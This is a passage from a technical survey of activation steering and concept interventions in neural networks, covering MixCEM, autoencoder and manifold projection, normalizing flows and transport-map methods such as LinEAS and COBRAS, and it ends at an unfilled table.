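In another test, models learned to tell whether 11 handwritten digits added up to more than a quarter of the largest possible sum, with concept labels for only five of the digits. At test time, digits from photographs of house numbers replaced the handwritten ones. After the concepts for all five labelled digits were corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 percentage points higher than the CEM's, 7 higher than IntCEM's and 3 higher than ProbCBM's. The gap to the CEM exaggerates the benefit, because the experimenters had trouble getting CEMs to learn this task.

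### Birds on misleading backgrounds

Noise makes a photograph harder to read, but an input can also be unusual because a pattern from training no longer holds. Koh and colleagues created the TravelingBirds dataset to test this. They gave the birds new backgrounds, so that each species appears against one kind of background in training and a different kind at test time. For example, yellow-headed blackbirds appear on aircraft carriers in training and in saunas at test time.

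With a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models on the new backgrounds, with and without corrections. After all corrections, it was more than 10 percentage points ahead of IntCEM. But with all the concepts, ProbCBMs, plain CBMs and hybrid CBMs were more accurate than MixCEM before corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that global embeddings help because they cannot carry information about the background. This fits ProbCBM's good result, but the experiment does not separate the effect of global embeddings from the effects of MixCEM's other parts. The entropy weight may contribute little here, because the network may still be confident about the wings in a sharp photograph of a bird in a sauna. The residual would then pass through almost unchanged.

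### What the bottleneck plots can show

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the bottlenecks with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay together. The CEM's bottlenecks for clean and noisy bird images formed separate groups, even after all the concepts had been corrected. MixCEM's bottlenecks for noisy images appeared to lie among those for clean images.

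The t-SNE plots fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence that MixCEM keeps its bottleneck in-distribution. Like plots of principal components, they can hide departures in other directions. t-SNE also does not reliably preserve the distance between groups or how spread out each one is, and the picture can change with its settings. IntCEM's corrected bottlenecks also stayed near the clean ones, and the researchers suggest that MixCEM responded better because its bottlenecks kept more of their usual variation, which is hard to judge from a t-SNE plot. Measuring each noisy bottleneck's distance to its nearest clean neighbours in the original space would test more directly whether it stays in-distribution.

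### Where MixCEM falls short

MixCEM did worse than the Bayes classifier on noisy CIFAR-10 images. It also did worse on faces at some levels of correction. With 60% of the concepts corrected, MixCEM reached 31% and the Bayes classifier reached 39%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame unreliable concept labels, which are hard for a network to learn. An image-text model produced the CIFAR-10 labels, and the face labels depend on subjective human judgement.

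Unreliable labels can't be the whole explanation, because the Bayes classifier used the same labels. On CIFAR-10, the plain CBM and ProbCBM also reached 89.3% and 90.9% on noisy images after all corrections. The weight of the prior error, λ_p, may be part of the problem. The researchers chose it by performance on validation images, using 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for every other dataset. Lower values had made corrections less effective on birds, so a larger weight might help on CIFAR-10 too.

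MixCEM also does not always recover the accuracy it has on clean photographs. With all available concepts corrected, noise still lowered its accuracy by 6 percentage points on birds with incomplete concepts and by 15 on animals. Only the residual contains information about the missing concepts, so reducing it removes useful evidence along with the noise.

A more basic problem is that the user may not be able to read the concept in a poor photograph either. A birdwatcher who can't see the wings can't correct the network's prediction about them, so a confident mistake passes through with most of its residual. The experiments don't cover this case, because the true concept values came from the dataset's labels however noisy the image was.

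### Later work on the bypass

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) extends the prior error to models without global embeddings. The new loss penalises a wrong label when every concept is set to its true value and the rest of the bottleneck is left as the network computed it from the photograph. With this loss, even a hybrid model with 22 concept scores and 500 unsupervised units responded well to corrections on a bird task with an incomplete set of concepts. Before corrections, it identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for a CBM whose label predictor was trained on true concept values.

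Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign if it supplies what the concepts leave out and each concept's own information stays in the part that a correction changes. But the new loss does not obviously protect against leakage poisoning, because it trains the label predictor to use the 500 extra units, which noise can still corrupt. MixCEM's prior error, in contrast, trains the label predictor without the photograph. The paper acknowledges the concern about unusual inputs but does not test it.

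Global embeddings can also make interventions ineffective. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that ProbCBM learns nearly identical "present" and "absent" vectors for a concept that its detector cannot recognise, so a correction hardly changes the input to the label predictor. ProbCBM trains these vectors to match the detector. MixCEM's prior error instead trains its own vectors to predict the label from true concept values, which should keep each concept's two vectors distinct whenever the concept helps with the task.

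*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) treats leakage poisoning as an established problem, citing a paper by De Santis and colleagues and the MixCEM work. It proposes limiting the bypass with a finite set of label predictors, and tests corrections on inputs that mix equal parts original data and random noise. The tests use four datasets where the true relationship between the concepts and the output is known, which makes it possible to check whether a label predictor closer to that relationship also responds better to corrections.

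## Projecting edits with autoencoders and fitted manifolds

When retraining a network is impractical, a generative prior can correct the edited activation instead. The simplest priors are flat subspaces and autoencoders, which describe where ordinary activations lie without assigning them probabilities.

### Principal subspaces

Suppose ordinary activations have mean μ and vary mostly in k perpendicular directions, their first k principal components. If the columns of B are unit vectors in those directions, projecting an edited activation z′ gives

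P(z′) = μ + BBᵀ(z′ − μ).

This keeps the part of z′ that lies in the principal subspace and replaces the rest with its average value.

With one component, the subspace in the wings and belly example is the diagonal, and projecting the edited bird at (1, −1) onto it gives (0, 0). This is an ordinary bird, but its wings have moved only halfway to the requested value. To get wings of 1, the user would have to set them to 3, since (3, −1) projects to (1, 1).

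*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) projects the steering vector v instead of the activation. At each layer it steers, the method finds the principal subspace of the activations from 500 prompts, with orthonormal basis B, and removes the part of v outside it. The edited activation is z + BBᵀv, so the part of the original activation z outside the subspace is unchanged. The paper tests subspaces of 4 to 256 dimensions at several steering strengths and looks for settings that no other setting beats on both trait strength and coherence. Projecting onto a smaller subspace removes more of v, possibly including the part that produces the trait.

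A subspace limits the direction of an edit but not its length, so an edit ten times as long would still lie on the bird's diagonal. A subspace also has no holes, so the smallest flat subspace containing the weekday loop, a plane, includes the loop's empty middle.

### What an autoencoder learns about edited activations

An autoencoder with nonlinear layers can fit a curved surface to activations. Its encoder compresses an activation z into a shorter code, its decoder turns the code back into an activation r(z), and training minimises the squared difference between z and r(z). If the layers are linear, the best solution is projection onto the principal subspace. To correct an edit, the user replaces the edited activation z′ with r(z′).

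However, training checks r only on ordinary activations. Place the seven weekdays evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51° apart, and consider three possible functions:

- leave every point where it is;
- move every point to the nearest point on the circle;
- move every point to the circle, and also turn it by 180° times its distance from the circle.

All three reconstruct the circle perfectly, but they move an edited activation halfway between the centre and Tuesday to different places. One leaves it in the empty middle, another moves it to Tuesday, and the third moves it to a point between Wednesday and Thursday. Restricting the code to a single number rules out leaving every point in place, because one number cannot smoothly record a position in the plane, but it still allows the third one's unwanted turn.

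*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes the goal for autoencoders as low reconstruction error on examples like the training data and high error almost everywhere else. Testing on ordinary held-out activations checks only the first part of that goal. A more useful test would be to disturb those activations in a known way and check whether the autoencoder recovers the originals.

Passing an activation through an autoencoder also loses detail, even if nobody has edited it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) avoids this by adding back what its model of the surface leaves out:

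z_final = r_edited + (z − r(z)),

where r_edited is the reconstruction after the edit. With no edit, this returns z exactly. The method models the surface with kernel principal component analysis, which finds principal components after a polynomial transformation, so a straight step in the new coordinates can follow a curve in the original space.

On a flat subspace, adding back the remainder has the same effect as projecting the steering vector, but on a curved surface the remainder may point the wrong way after the edit. For example, if an activation lies 0.1 outside a circle and the edit moves it to the opposite side, the remainder still points in its original direction, so the activation ends up 0.1 inside the circle.

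### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder learns from disturbed activations. It receives an ordinary activation plus random noise and has to output the original. Under squared error, the best output for a noisy input x is the average of the clean activations that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², that average equals

r(x) = x + σ²·∇log p_σ(x),

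where p_σ is the density of ordinary activations after adding the noise. The gradient ∇log p_σ points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so the output minus the input is a step towards higher density. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) established this link for a very broad family of autoencoders, extending an earlier result by Vincent. As *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) explains, with small noise the step estimates the gradient for the original data.

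With noise of variance 0.1, the ideal denoiser moves the bird with white wings and a dark belly from (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), then to (0.25, −0.25), and eventually to the average bird at (0, 0). Each step makes the bird more plausible but undoes more of the edit. If the user holds the wings at 1 and lets the denoiser change only the belly, the belly settles at 0.82, close to the expected value of 0.9 for those wings. Denoising therefore has to be combined with something that preserves the edit.

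Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, combined these two forces in an early use of a learned prior over a classifier's features. They wanted to generate images of a chosen class, such as a type of flower. Their method searched over h, a list of 4,096 features from the image classifier AlexNet, while a generator G turned each h into an image. The search repeated the update

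h ← h + ε₁(r(h) − h) + ε₂·∇log C(G(h)) + noise,

where C is the probability that a classifier gives the chosen class. The ε₁ term moves h towards ordinary features and the ε₂ term towards the class.

The denoising autoencoder alone helped little. The images looked much like those from an earlier method with a simple Gaussian prior, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder had modelled the features poorly. They got better and more varied images by replacing it with two steps, in which the generator turned h into an image and AlexNet turned that image back into features. The resulting features are ones AlexNet computes for some image, although that image may be unnatural. They trained the best version without noise, so the density formula no longer strictly applies to it.

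A large ε₁ made the images generic instead of typical of their class, as when the denoiser undoes the bird's edit. When a captioning network replaced the classifier, the search sometimes found unrecognisable images with high scores, so even a strong prior did not always keep the images realistic.

A denoising autoencoder can also leave an implausible activation unchanged, so low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an activation is ordinary. *Representation Learning* (2012) points out that the gradient is zero at the low points of the density as well as at its peaks. At the centre of the weekday circle, the pulls from all sides cancel, so the denoiser returns the centre.

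If the training noise is weak, the autoencoder learns only about the area close to ordinary activations, and a large edit may land outside it. Stronger noise covers a wider area but blurs the density, which can erase fine structure such as the gap in the middle of a loop.

### Why sparse autoencoders are doubtful projectors

Sparse autoencoders seem a natural choice, since researchers already use them to edit language models. They reconstruct an activation as

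r(z) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction and only a few of the strengths fᵢ are above zero. Raising one strength by δ adds δ·dᵢ to the activation. This is an ordinary steering vector, with the same risk of leaving the distribution.

Passing an edited activation through a sparse autoencoder may not repair it, because sparsity limits how many features are active but not which ones appear together. Suppose pale wings and pale bellies have separate features. A bird with pale wings and a dark belly then uses fewer features than a typical pale-winged bird, which also has a pale belly, so it is easy to reconstruct even though it is rare. Similarly, if weekday activations form a loop and each day has its own feature, reconstructing a point in the middle of the loop may take only the Monday and Thursday features at half strength.

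A trained sparse autoencoder may divide up these concepts differently, so the examples give reason for doubt but don't prove failure. Still, the autoencoder's design assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Wurgaft and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the tools motivated by this assumption, and argue that steering needs a different geometry when a concept's representation is curved.

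### When projection comes too late

Even a perfect projector cannot repair every edit. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a unit circle with Monday at 0°, Thursday is at about 154°, and the midpoint of the straight line between them has a radius of only 0.22. The nearest point on the circle is midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, which is reasonable. But this close to the centre, a sideways error of 0.1 turns the projected point by 24°, almost half the gap between two days, compared with about 6° for the same error on the circle. Steady movement along the line also produces uneven movement on the circle, with the projected point covering more than half of the arc during the middle fifth of the line.

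On a circle of 12 months, January and July are opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre, which is equally close to every point on the circle, so its projection onto the circle is undefined. In practice, a tiny error would determine whether the result was April or October.

A fixed steering vector can cause an even larger error. Subtracting Monday's activation from Thursday's gives a vector that moves Monday three days later. Adding the same vector to Friday's activation should give Monday's, but it gives a point at radius 2.8, and the nearest point on the circle is midway between Thursday and Friday. Projecting onto the circle therefore produces an ordinary activation that represents the wrong day.

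### Manifold steering

Manifold steering, the method that Wurgaft and colleagues used to move between weekdays, avoids these problems by moving along the fitted curve from the start. It works as follows:

1. Collect the model's activations at one layer for all the questions in a task, and reduce them to 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of questions with the same answer. Each average is a concept centroid.
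3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the centroids in order. For cyclic concepts, close it into a loop.
4. Give each point on the curve a coordinate u, such as an angle for weekdays or a position in the sequence for ages.
5. Move from u₀ to u₁ through the points s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁) as t goes from 0 to 1, where s turns a coordinate into a point on the curve.
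6. Put the resulting 64 components into the original activation and leave the rest of it unchanged.

In these coordinates, "three days later" is roughly the same step from every day, and January to July has two well-defined routes.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sums about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice. They also fitted a curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. If the shape of the activations matters, distances along the activation curve should match distances along the output curve, and edits along the activation curve should produce outputs near the output curve. They measured the distance between an output p and a point q on the output curve as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. They then added up each output's distance to the nearest point on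 the curve over 50 steps.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Total distance from ordinary outputs, along the curve | Total distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations come from the unedited model. The distances from ordinary outputs are harder to interpret because the two kinds of edit differed in more than their path. Straight edits overwrote the whole activation of 4,096 numbers, while edits along the curve changed only the 64 components. Some of the roughly threefold difference in distance may come from information about the question that only the straight edits erased. Comparing the two path lengths doesn't resolve this, since it leaves out the overwritten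 part.

A search in the opposite direction avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line and changing only 32 components. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, the weakest case, while straight lines scored 0.42 and 0.24. On every task except weekdays, the search also penalized activations with unusually large norms, evidently because unnatural activations can produce natural outputs too.

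Curves worked better than straight lines in other experiments too. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predictions between number distributions with different means, and a fitted spline kept them much closer to the intended distributions than a straight line did. In a small model that predicts frames of a car driving up a hill, Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight edits blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination, while edits along the curve moved it smoothly. They also fitted two-dimensional surfaces to grids of words, on which they could change a word's row without changing its column.

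The method adds little for a yes-or-no concept such as white wings, because there are only two centroids and a natural cubic spline through two points is a straight line. It also needs labels and a known order, and the tests covered only concepts that the model outputs directly in its next word. Nobody knows yet whether a concept such as refusal has a curve that would work as well.

Moving to the curve also discards differences between questions with the same answer, at least within the 64 components, and some of these differences matter. In a larger Llama model, the weekday loops for sums with small numbers and those for sums with large numbers lay at different places along a cylinder-like surface, and the model was less certain on the loops for larger numbers. Projecting everything onto one average loop could make an uncertain model look confident.

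### Learning the geometry without labelled centroids

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* replaces the centroids and their order with a geometry-aware autoencoder. Training compares pairs of questions by the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of words, such as the seven weekdays. The encoder learns to place the two questions' activations close together when these probabilities are similar and far apart when they differ. Nobody has to label individual questions or specify that weekdays form a loop.

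To steer between two activations, the method starts with a straight line of 50 steps and adjusts the intermediate points to minimise the path's length,

Σ √(|J·Δ|² + ε|Δ|²).

Here Δ is one step, J describes how the encoder's code changes around that point, and ε is a small positive number. The formula gives a large value to steps that change the predicted output a lot and a value near zero to steps that leave it unchanged.

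The main version therefore learns which activations have similar outputs, not which are common. It penalizes off-manifold movement only slightly if the encoder treats that movement as irrelevant to the output. The method can find a smooth path between two answers, but it doesn't provide a generative prior for evaluating arbitrary edits.

The table compares it with a straight line and a labelled spline on the same four tasks. The distances from ordinary outputs are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues. The target probability is the probability of the intended answer at the end of the path, which is the same for the straight line and the spline.

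| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, labelled spline | Output distance, learned path | Target probability, line and spline | Target probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 7 answers | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months, 12 answers | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters, 22 answers | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages, about 91 answers | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

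The learned path was more natural on weekdays and months but less natural on letters and ages. For ages, it reached the right answer but passed through only 14% of the answers in between, compared with 95% for the labelled spline.

This comparison favours the learned path, which replaces the whole activation while the line and spline change only 64 components. Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison favoured the alternative to the straight line in the same way. The learned path's higher target probabilities must come from replacing the rest of the activation rather than from the path's shape, because its endpoints are fixed in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* acknowledges the mismatch and suggests testing straight lines and splines that also replace the whole activation.

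The results also complicate the case for labelled splines, which did about as well as straight lines when both were confined to the same 64 components. Neither steered the model effectively on weekdays, where a weekday was the model's top answer at only 4% to 5% of the points along the paths. Autoencoders working in the 64 components, including one trained only to reconstruct, had equally little effect. Because the edits barely moved the model, these tests cannot show which geometry is better.

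For the days of the week, the researchers also calculated the output-based path length exactly, by differentiating through the model's last layers. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the paths would also be similar if neither search had moved far from it.

### Predicting the activation from the desired state

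A network can learn what activation should accompany a desired state, instead of repairing an edit. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested this with models that predict the next move in the board game Othello or the next frame in Rayworld, a simple world with two moving discs. Each Rayworld frame shows the discs as a row of brightness values, one per ray of vision.

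Their inverse map g is a small network that takes a complete state s, such as the colour of every token on the board, and outputs an activation g(s). They trained it on about 1.2 million ordinary pairs of states and activations. To make an edit, they flipped one token or moved one disc in the state, then replaced the model's latest activation at one layer with g of the new state.

They compared this with two edits that use probes. One makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the target, with adjustable strength. The other takes repeated gradient steps using a nonlinear probe. They also tried replacing the activation with the average of the ten training activations whose states were closest to the target. The table shows how far each edit moved the prediction, on a scale from −1 for the original state to +1 for the edited one.

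| Environment | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Inverse map | Nearest training activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.66 | −0.70 |
| Othello, simpler placement and no flipping | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 | −0.82 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

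In Rayworld, the linear edit could make the probe output exactly the right disc position while barely changing the predicted frame. The inverse map, trained on the same data, moved the disc in the predicted frame. Averaging real activations was less effective, especially in Othello, where even the closest training boards could differ from the target in cells that mattered.

The inverse map can succeed even if its activations are atypical. Training with squared error makes g(s) approximate the average of the activations that occur with state s, and the average of points in a curved set can lie outside the set. In Rayworld with 128 rays, the map explained only 34% of the variation in activations at the layer where its edits worked best. The remaining variation apparently had little effect on the next frame. Brodjian and colleagues found that the map worked by writing an approximation of the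 frame the model was already preparing to output, so it may not have changed any internal representation of where the discs are.

The map also depends on how the experimenters fit it. Without flipping, no Othello game can produce a board that differs from a real one by a single token's colour. This does not seem to explain the failure in the third row, because a map trained only on activations from the step being edited scored 0.86 on the same boards. That map still failed at steps where the other player was to move.

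For the birdwatcher, the main obstacle is that a concept list leaves out much of what is in the photograph. A map that received only "white wings" would output something like the average white-winged bird and erase everything else. Giving the map the original activation as well would preserve more, as StyleRig, an earlier system for editing faces, does with its own internal state. But the map would then have to learn which parts to keep, and ordinary pairs don't show the same bird before and after its wing colour changes.

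Edits to a model that generates sequences may also fade. In Rayworld, one inverse-map edit scored 0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 on the frame after that, when the prediction largely returned to the disc's old path. This happened because the model was reading the earlier frames again, which still showed the disc in its original position. Brodjian and colleagues made the edit last by calculating where the moved disc would have been at each earlier step and using the inverse map to regenerate those frames too. They could calculate these positions because Rayworld's motion is simple enough to run backwards.

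## Editing through normalizing flows and transport maps

A normalizing flow is an invertible network T that maps an activation z to a code u = T(z) of the same dimension. Since T⁻¹(u) returns exactly z, the code loses no information about the original activation, unlike Brodjian and colleagues' inverse map. Training adjusts T so that the codes of ordinary activations follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1.

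If one coordinate of the code represents the concept, an intervention takes three steps:

1. Compute the code of the original activation.
2. Change the concept's coordinate and leave the others alone.
3. Run the flow backwards to get the edited activation.

A flow is also a generative prior, because the change-of-variables formula gives the density of any activation:

log p(z) = log p_code(T(z)) + log |det J(z)|.

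J(z) is the matrix of T's derivatives at z, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T stretches a small volume around z. To make the codes Gaussian, T stretches a region more when ordinary activations are packed more tightly there. Training maximises the average of log p(z) over ordinary activations. If T is linear, p(z) is the Gaussian prior from the wings and belly example.

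### A curved example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, x₁, measures the concept and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second, x₂, is x₁² plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. The activation to be edited is (0, 0), and the user wants x₁ to be 2.

The straight edit gives (2, 0). Ordinary activations with x₁ = 2 have an x₂ of about 4, so at that value of x₁ the edit is 8 standard deviations from the curve. A Gaussian prior doesn't help. Because x₁ and x₁² are uncorrelated, the covariance-aware edit is also (2, 0). Projecting (2, 0) to the nearest point on the curve gives about (0.84, 0.70), which undoes more than half of the edit.

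In the coordinates u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = x₂ − x₁², the original activation has the code (0, 0), and the edit changes it to (2, 0). Converting back with x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = u₂ + u₁² gives (2, 4), which lies on the curve. An activation that started slightly above the curve, at (0, 0.3), would end at (2, 4.3), so it would keep the 0.3 offset that projection onto the curve would remove. The determinant of J is 1 everywhere, and by the formula, the density at the activation (2, 4) is about 80 trillion times the density at the activation (2, 0).

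Practical flows stack many steps of this kind, known as coupling layers. Each layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute how much to shift and rescale the rest. The unchanged coordinates make the step easy to reverse, and the determinant is the product of the scaling factors.

### What invertibility leaves open

The coordinates v₁ = x₁ and v₂ = x₂ + x₁² are also invertible, but editing with them gives (2, −4), 16 standard deviations from the curve. Training for likelihood rules this map out because its codes do not follow the Gaussian.

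Even the right flow maps an extreme code to an extreme activation. Setting u₁ to 10 gives (10, 100), which lies on the curve but is ten standard deviations from the average in x₁. The label predictor has almost certainly never received anything like it, so the user still has to keep the concept's coordinate within its usual range, as with percentile values.

Likelihood does not determine which coordinate represents the concept. Rotating a Gaussian code gives another Gaussian code with the same likelihood, but each new coordinate mixes the concept with other information. Identifying the concept's coordinate therefore requires labels, but a very flexible map can fit labels too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a map aligning a network with an algorithm always exists, and reports learning invertible maps of this kind even for networks that do not solve the task.

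### Flows for image networks

The first direct precedent is a flow for the hidden layers of existing image networks. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, divided its code into groups of coordinates called factors, one for each concept and one for everything else. They trained it on pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. For a pair a and b that shares concept F, the loss is

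‖T(zᵃ)‖² − log|det J(zᵃ)| + ‖T(zᵇ)_rest‖² − log|det J(zᵇ)| + ‖T(zᵇ)_F − ρ·T(zᵃ)_F‖²/(1 − ρ²).

The last term makes the two images' codes similar in factor F, to a degree set by ρ, a number between 0 and 1. The other terms come from the change-of-variables formula and make the codes Gaussian, with no link between the two images in the remaining factors.

One of the tests edited a 64-dimensional layer of a classifier of coloured digits. Changing the digit factor changed the predicted digit, while changing the colour factor had almost no effect. In a larger animal classifier, predictions depended on how round the shapes in the picture were but not on whether the picture was grey. Esser and colleagues varied each factor with a random walk that drifts back towards the average, which kept the codes typical. They studied which properties the classifiers use and did not test whether correcting a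 concept improves a prediction.

They also used flows on autoencoders. Decoding random codes for faces gave a Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, of 20.2. The best of five other image generators scored 30.3, so the flow seems to have captured the distribution of the autoencoder's activations well. But when they moved codes in the average direction from beardless to bearded faces, three of their four examples also changed gender. Beards and gender are strongly correlated in the data, and nothing in training a flow without labels encourages it to separate them. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) also used invertible networks to edit the representations of existing image networks, and to recover the image properties that those representations leave out.

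Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleFlow*, gave the concepts to the flow as a separate input instead of assigning them coordinates. Their flow works on the 512 numbers from which StyleGAN, an image generator, produces a face. To edit a face with activation w and attributes a, they compute

u = T(w; a), then w′ = T⁻¹(u; a′),

where a′ contains the new attributes. The code u holds whatever the attributes don't explain, such as the person's identity. In the wings and belly example, a flow that receives only the wings as an attribute would store how much the belly differs from what the wings predict. The edit would give (1, 0.8), the same as the covariance-aware formula. If the flow received both as attributes and the user changed only the wings, it would have to produce the implausible bird at (1, −1).

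StyleFlow is a continuous flow. A network gives a velocity at each point and time, and moving an activation along that velocity turns it into a code. The log-density changes by the integral of the trace of the velocity's derivative matrix, which replaces the determinant. Abdal and colleagues trained the flow to maximize likelihood on 10,000 generated faces with 17 attribute values each, and estimated the trace by random sampling.

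After a series of edits to pose, lighting and expression, the images had an FID of 53.15, against 64.69 for the best competing method. A face recogniser still identified the same person in 95% of cases, compared with 55%. The direction of the same kind of edit varied by up to 36° between faces, while the competing methods added the same vector to every face.

The paper's claim that its formulation guarantees in-distribution edits is too strong. An unusual starting activation has an unusual code, so the edited activation is unusual too. Abdal and colleagues acknowledge that fitting StyleGAN's numbers to a real photograph can produce such activations. Their best version also writes the edited numbers into only some of the generator's 18 input positions and keeps the old ones elsewhere. The flow was not trained on these mixtures, so its density does not show whether they are in-distribution.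 A straight-line approximation of the curved path still beat the competing methods, so the curve was not essential.

### Matching activations one coordinate at a time

Transport maps use two sets of real activations, such as those for toxic and non-toxic sentences, to transform the first distribution into the second without a Gaussian code. For a single coordinate, the best map sends each value to the target value with the same rank, so the 90th percentile of the source becomes the 90th percentile of the target.

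*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Linear-AcT, which approximates this map with a straight line, a·ω + β, for each coordinate. The method sorts the source and target values, pairs them by rank and fits the line by least squares. Suppose the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Adding the difference in means, as an ordinary steering vector does, moves a source value of 4 to 7, four standard deviations above the target's mean. The line moves it to 5, which is two standard deviations above the target's mean, just as 4 is two standard deviations above the source's.

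Rodríguez and colleagues add two safeguards. A strength between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves towards its target, and in tasks that remove a behaviour, the map changes only values within the range of the source examples. They also fit the maps in layer order, so that each map accounts for the earlier edits.

But the maps match each coordinate separately, so they don't correct differences in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose pale wings go with pale bellies in the source and with dark bellies in the target, but each feature has the same distribution in both. The maps then change nothing. More generally, each map is a rising line, which keeps the order of the values in its coordinate, so the edited activations keep the source's pattern of dependence. The method also fits the maps to activations averaged over all the tokens of a text, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes.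 Single tokens usually vary more than such averages, so a map that matches the averages may not match the activations it changes during generation.

Other affine edits make do with even less information. *MidSteer* (2026) describes removing a concept as subtracting the part of the activation that lies along a steering vector s, and switching the concept as subtracting twice that part:

z′ = z − 2(s·z)s/|s|².

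This reflects the activation across a plane through the origin, so its norm stays the same. If s covers only the wings, the reflection moves the dark bird at (−1, −1) to the implausible point (1, −1). If s weights wings and belly equally, the bird moves to (1, 1).

### Training the maps together

LinEAS uses the same kind of line for each coordinate but trains the lines in all layers at once. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) run the source sentences through the edited model and the target sentences through the original. They sort each coordinate's values from the two runs separately, then minimise the squared differences between the sorted lists, summed over coordinates and layers. An optional penalty leaves most coordinates unedited. The loss still compares one coordinate at a time, so LinEAS does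 not model the joint density of activations.

The LinEAS maps were fitted with 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS reduced the share of toxic completions from 4.00% to 0.73%, compared with 1.60% for Linear-AcT. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.0% to 52.2%. Adding the difference in means at every layer cut toxicity almost as much, to 0.80%, but reduced MMLU accuracy to 26.9%, about what guessing would give. LinEAS also beat Linear-AcT on two Qwen models, but the two were about equal on DeepSeek-7B. Fitting LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT. With the penalty, editing about 1% of the coordinates in Qwen-7B reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them, with less damage to general ability.

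Combining two edits was harder than applying one. The researchers trained separate maps for five concepts, such as "night" and "elephant", and applied them to Gemma2-2B in pairs. Linear-AcT produced both concepts in 1.3% of its stories and LinEAS in 19%, while asking the model for both concepts worked 17% of the time. With one concept at a time, Linear-AcT did better than LinEAS, at 82% against 73%. The pairs probably worked poorly because the second map receives activations that the first has already changed, and it was not trained on such activations.

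### Building a bridge between two sets of activations

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (COBRAS; Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) takes the whole activation into account. It starts from a Schrödinger bridge, which is the random process closest to undirected diffusion among all those that turn one distribution into another. Because norms at a given layer vary little, the method places the activations on a sphere and restores the original norm after the edit.

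COBRAS learns weights for pairs of undesired and desired examples. The weights favour pairs that are close together, and each example gets the same total weight as the others in its set. To steer an activation, COBRAS moves it in small steps towards the desired examples near it and away from the undesired ones, recalculating the direction at each step.

In theory, the bridge has a density at every moment, equal to the product of two functions up to a constant. In practice, Dalili and colleagues use a smoothed version of this product to score how similar a prompt is to the examples. If r is the share of reference prompts that are more similar to the examples than this one, the edit is multiplied by

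g = min{1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)}.

With p = 0.9, a prompt at r = 0.95 gets half the usual edit, and a prompt less similar than every reference prompt gets none. This gate uses the activation before the edit, so it prevents the method from steering unfamiliar prompts but does not check whether the edited activation is plausible.

The table compares COBRAS with simpler methods on four language models. The first number in each cell is a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The second is a toxicity score for continuations of risky prompts, where lower is better.

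| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
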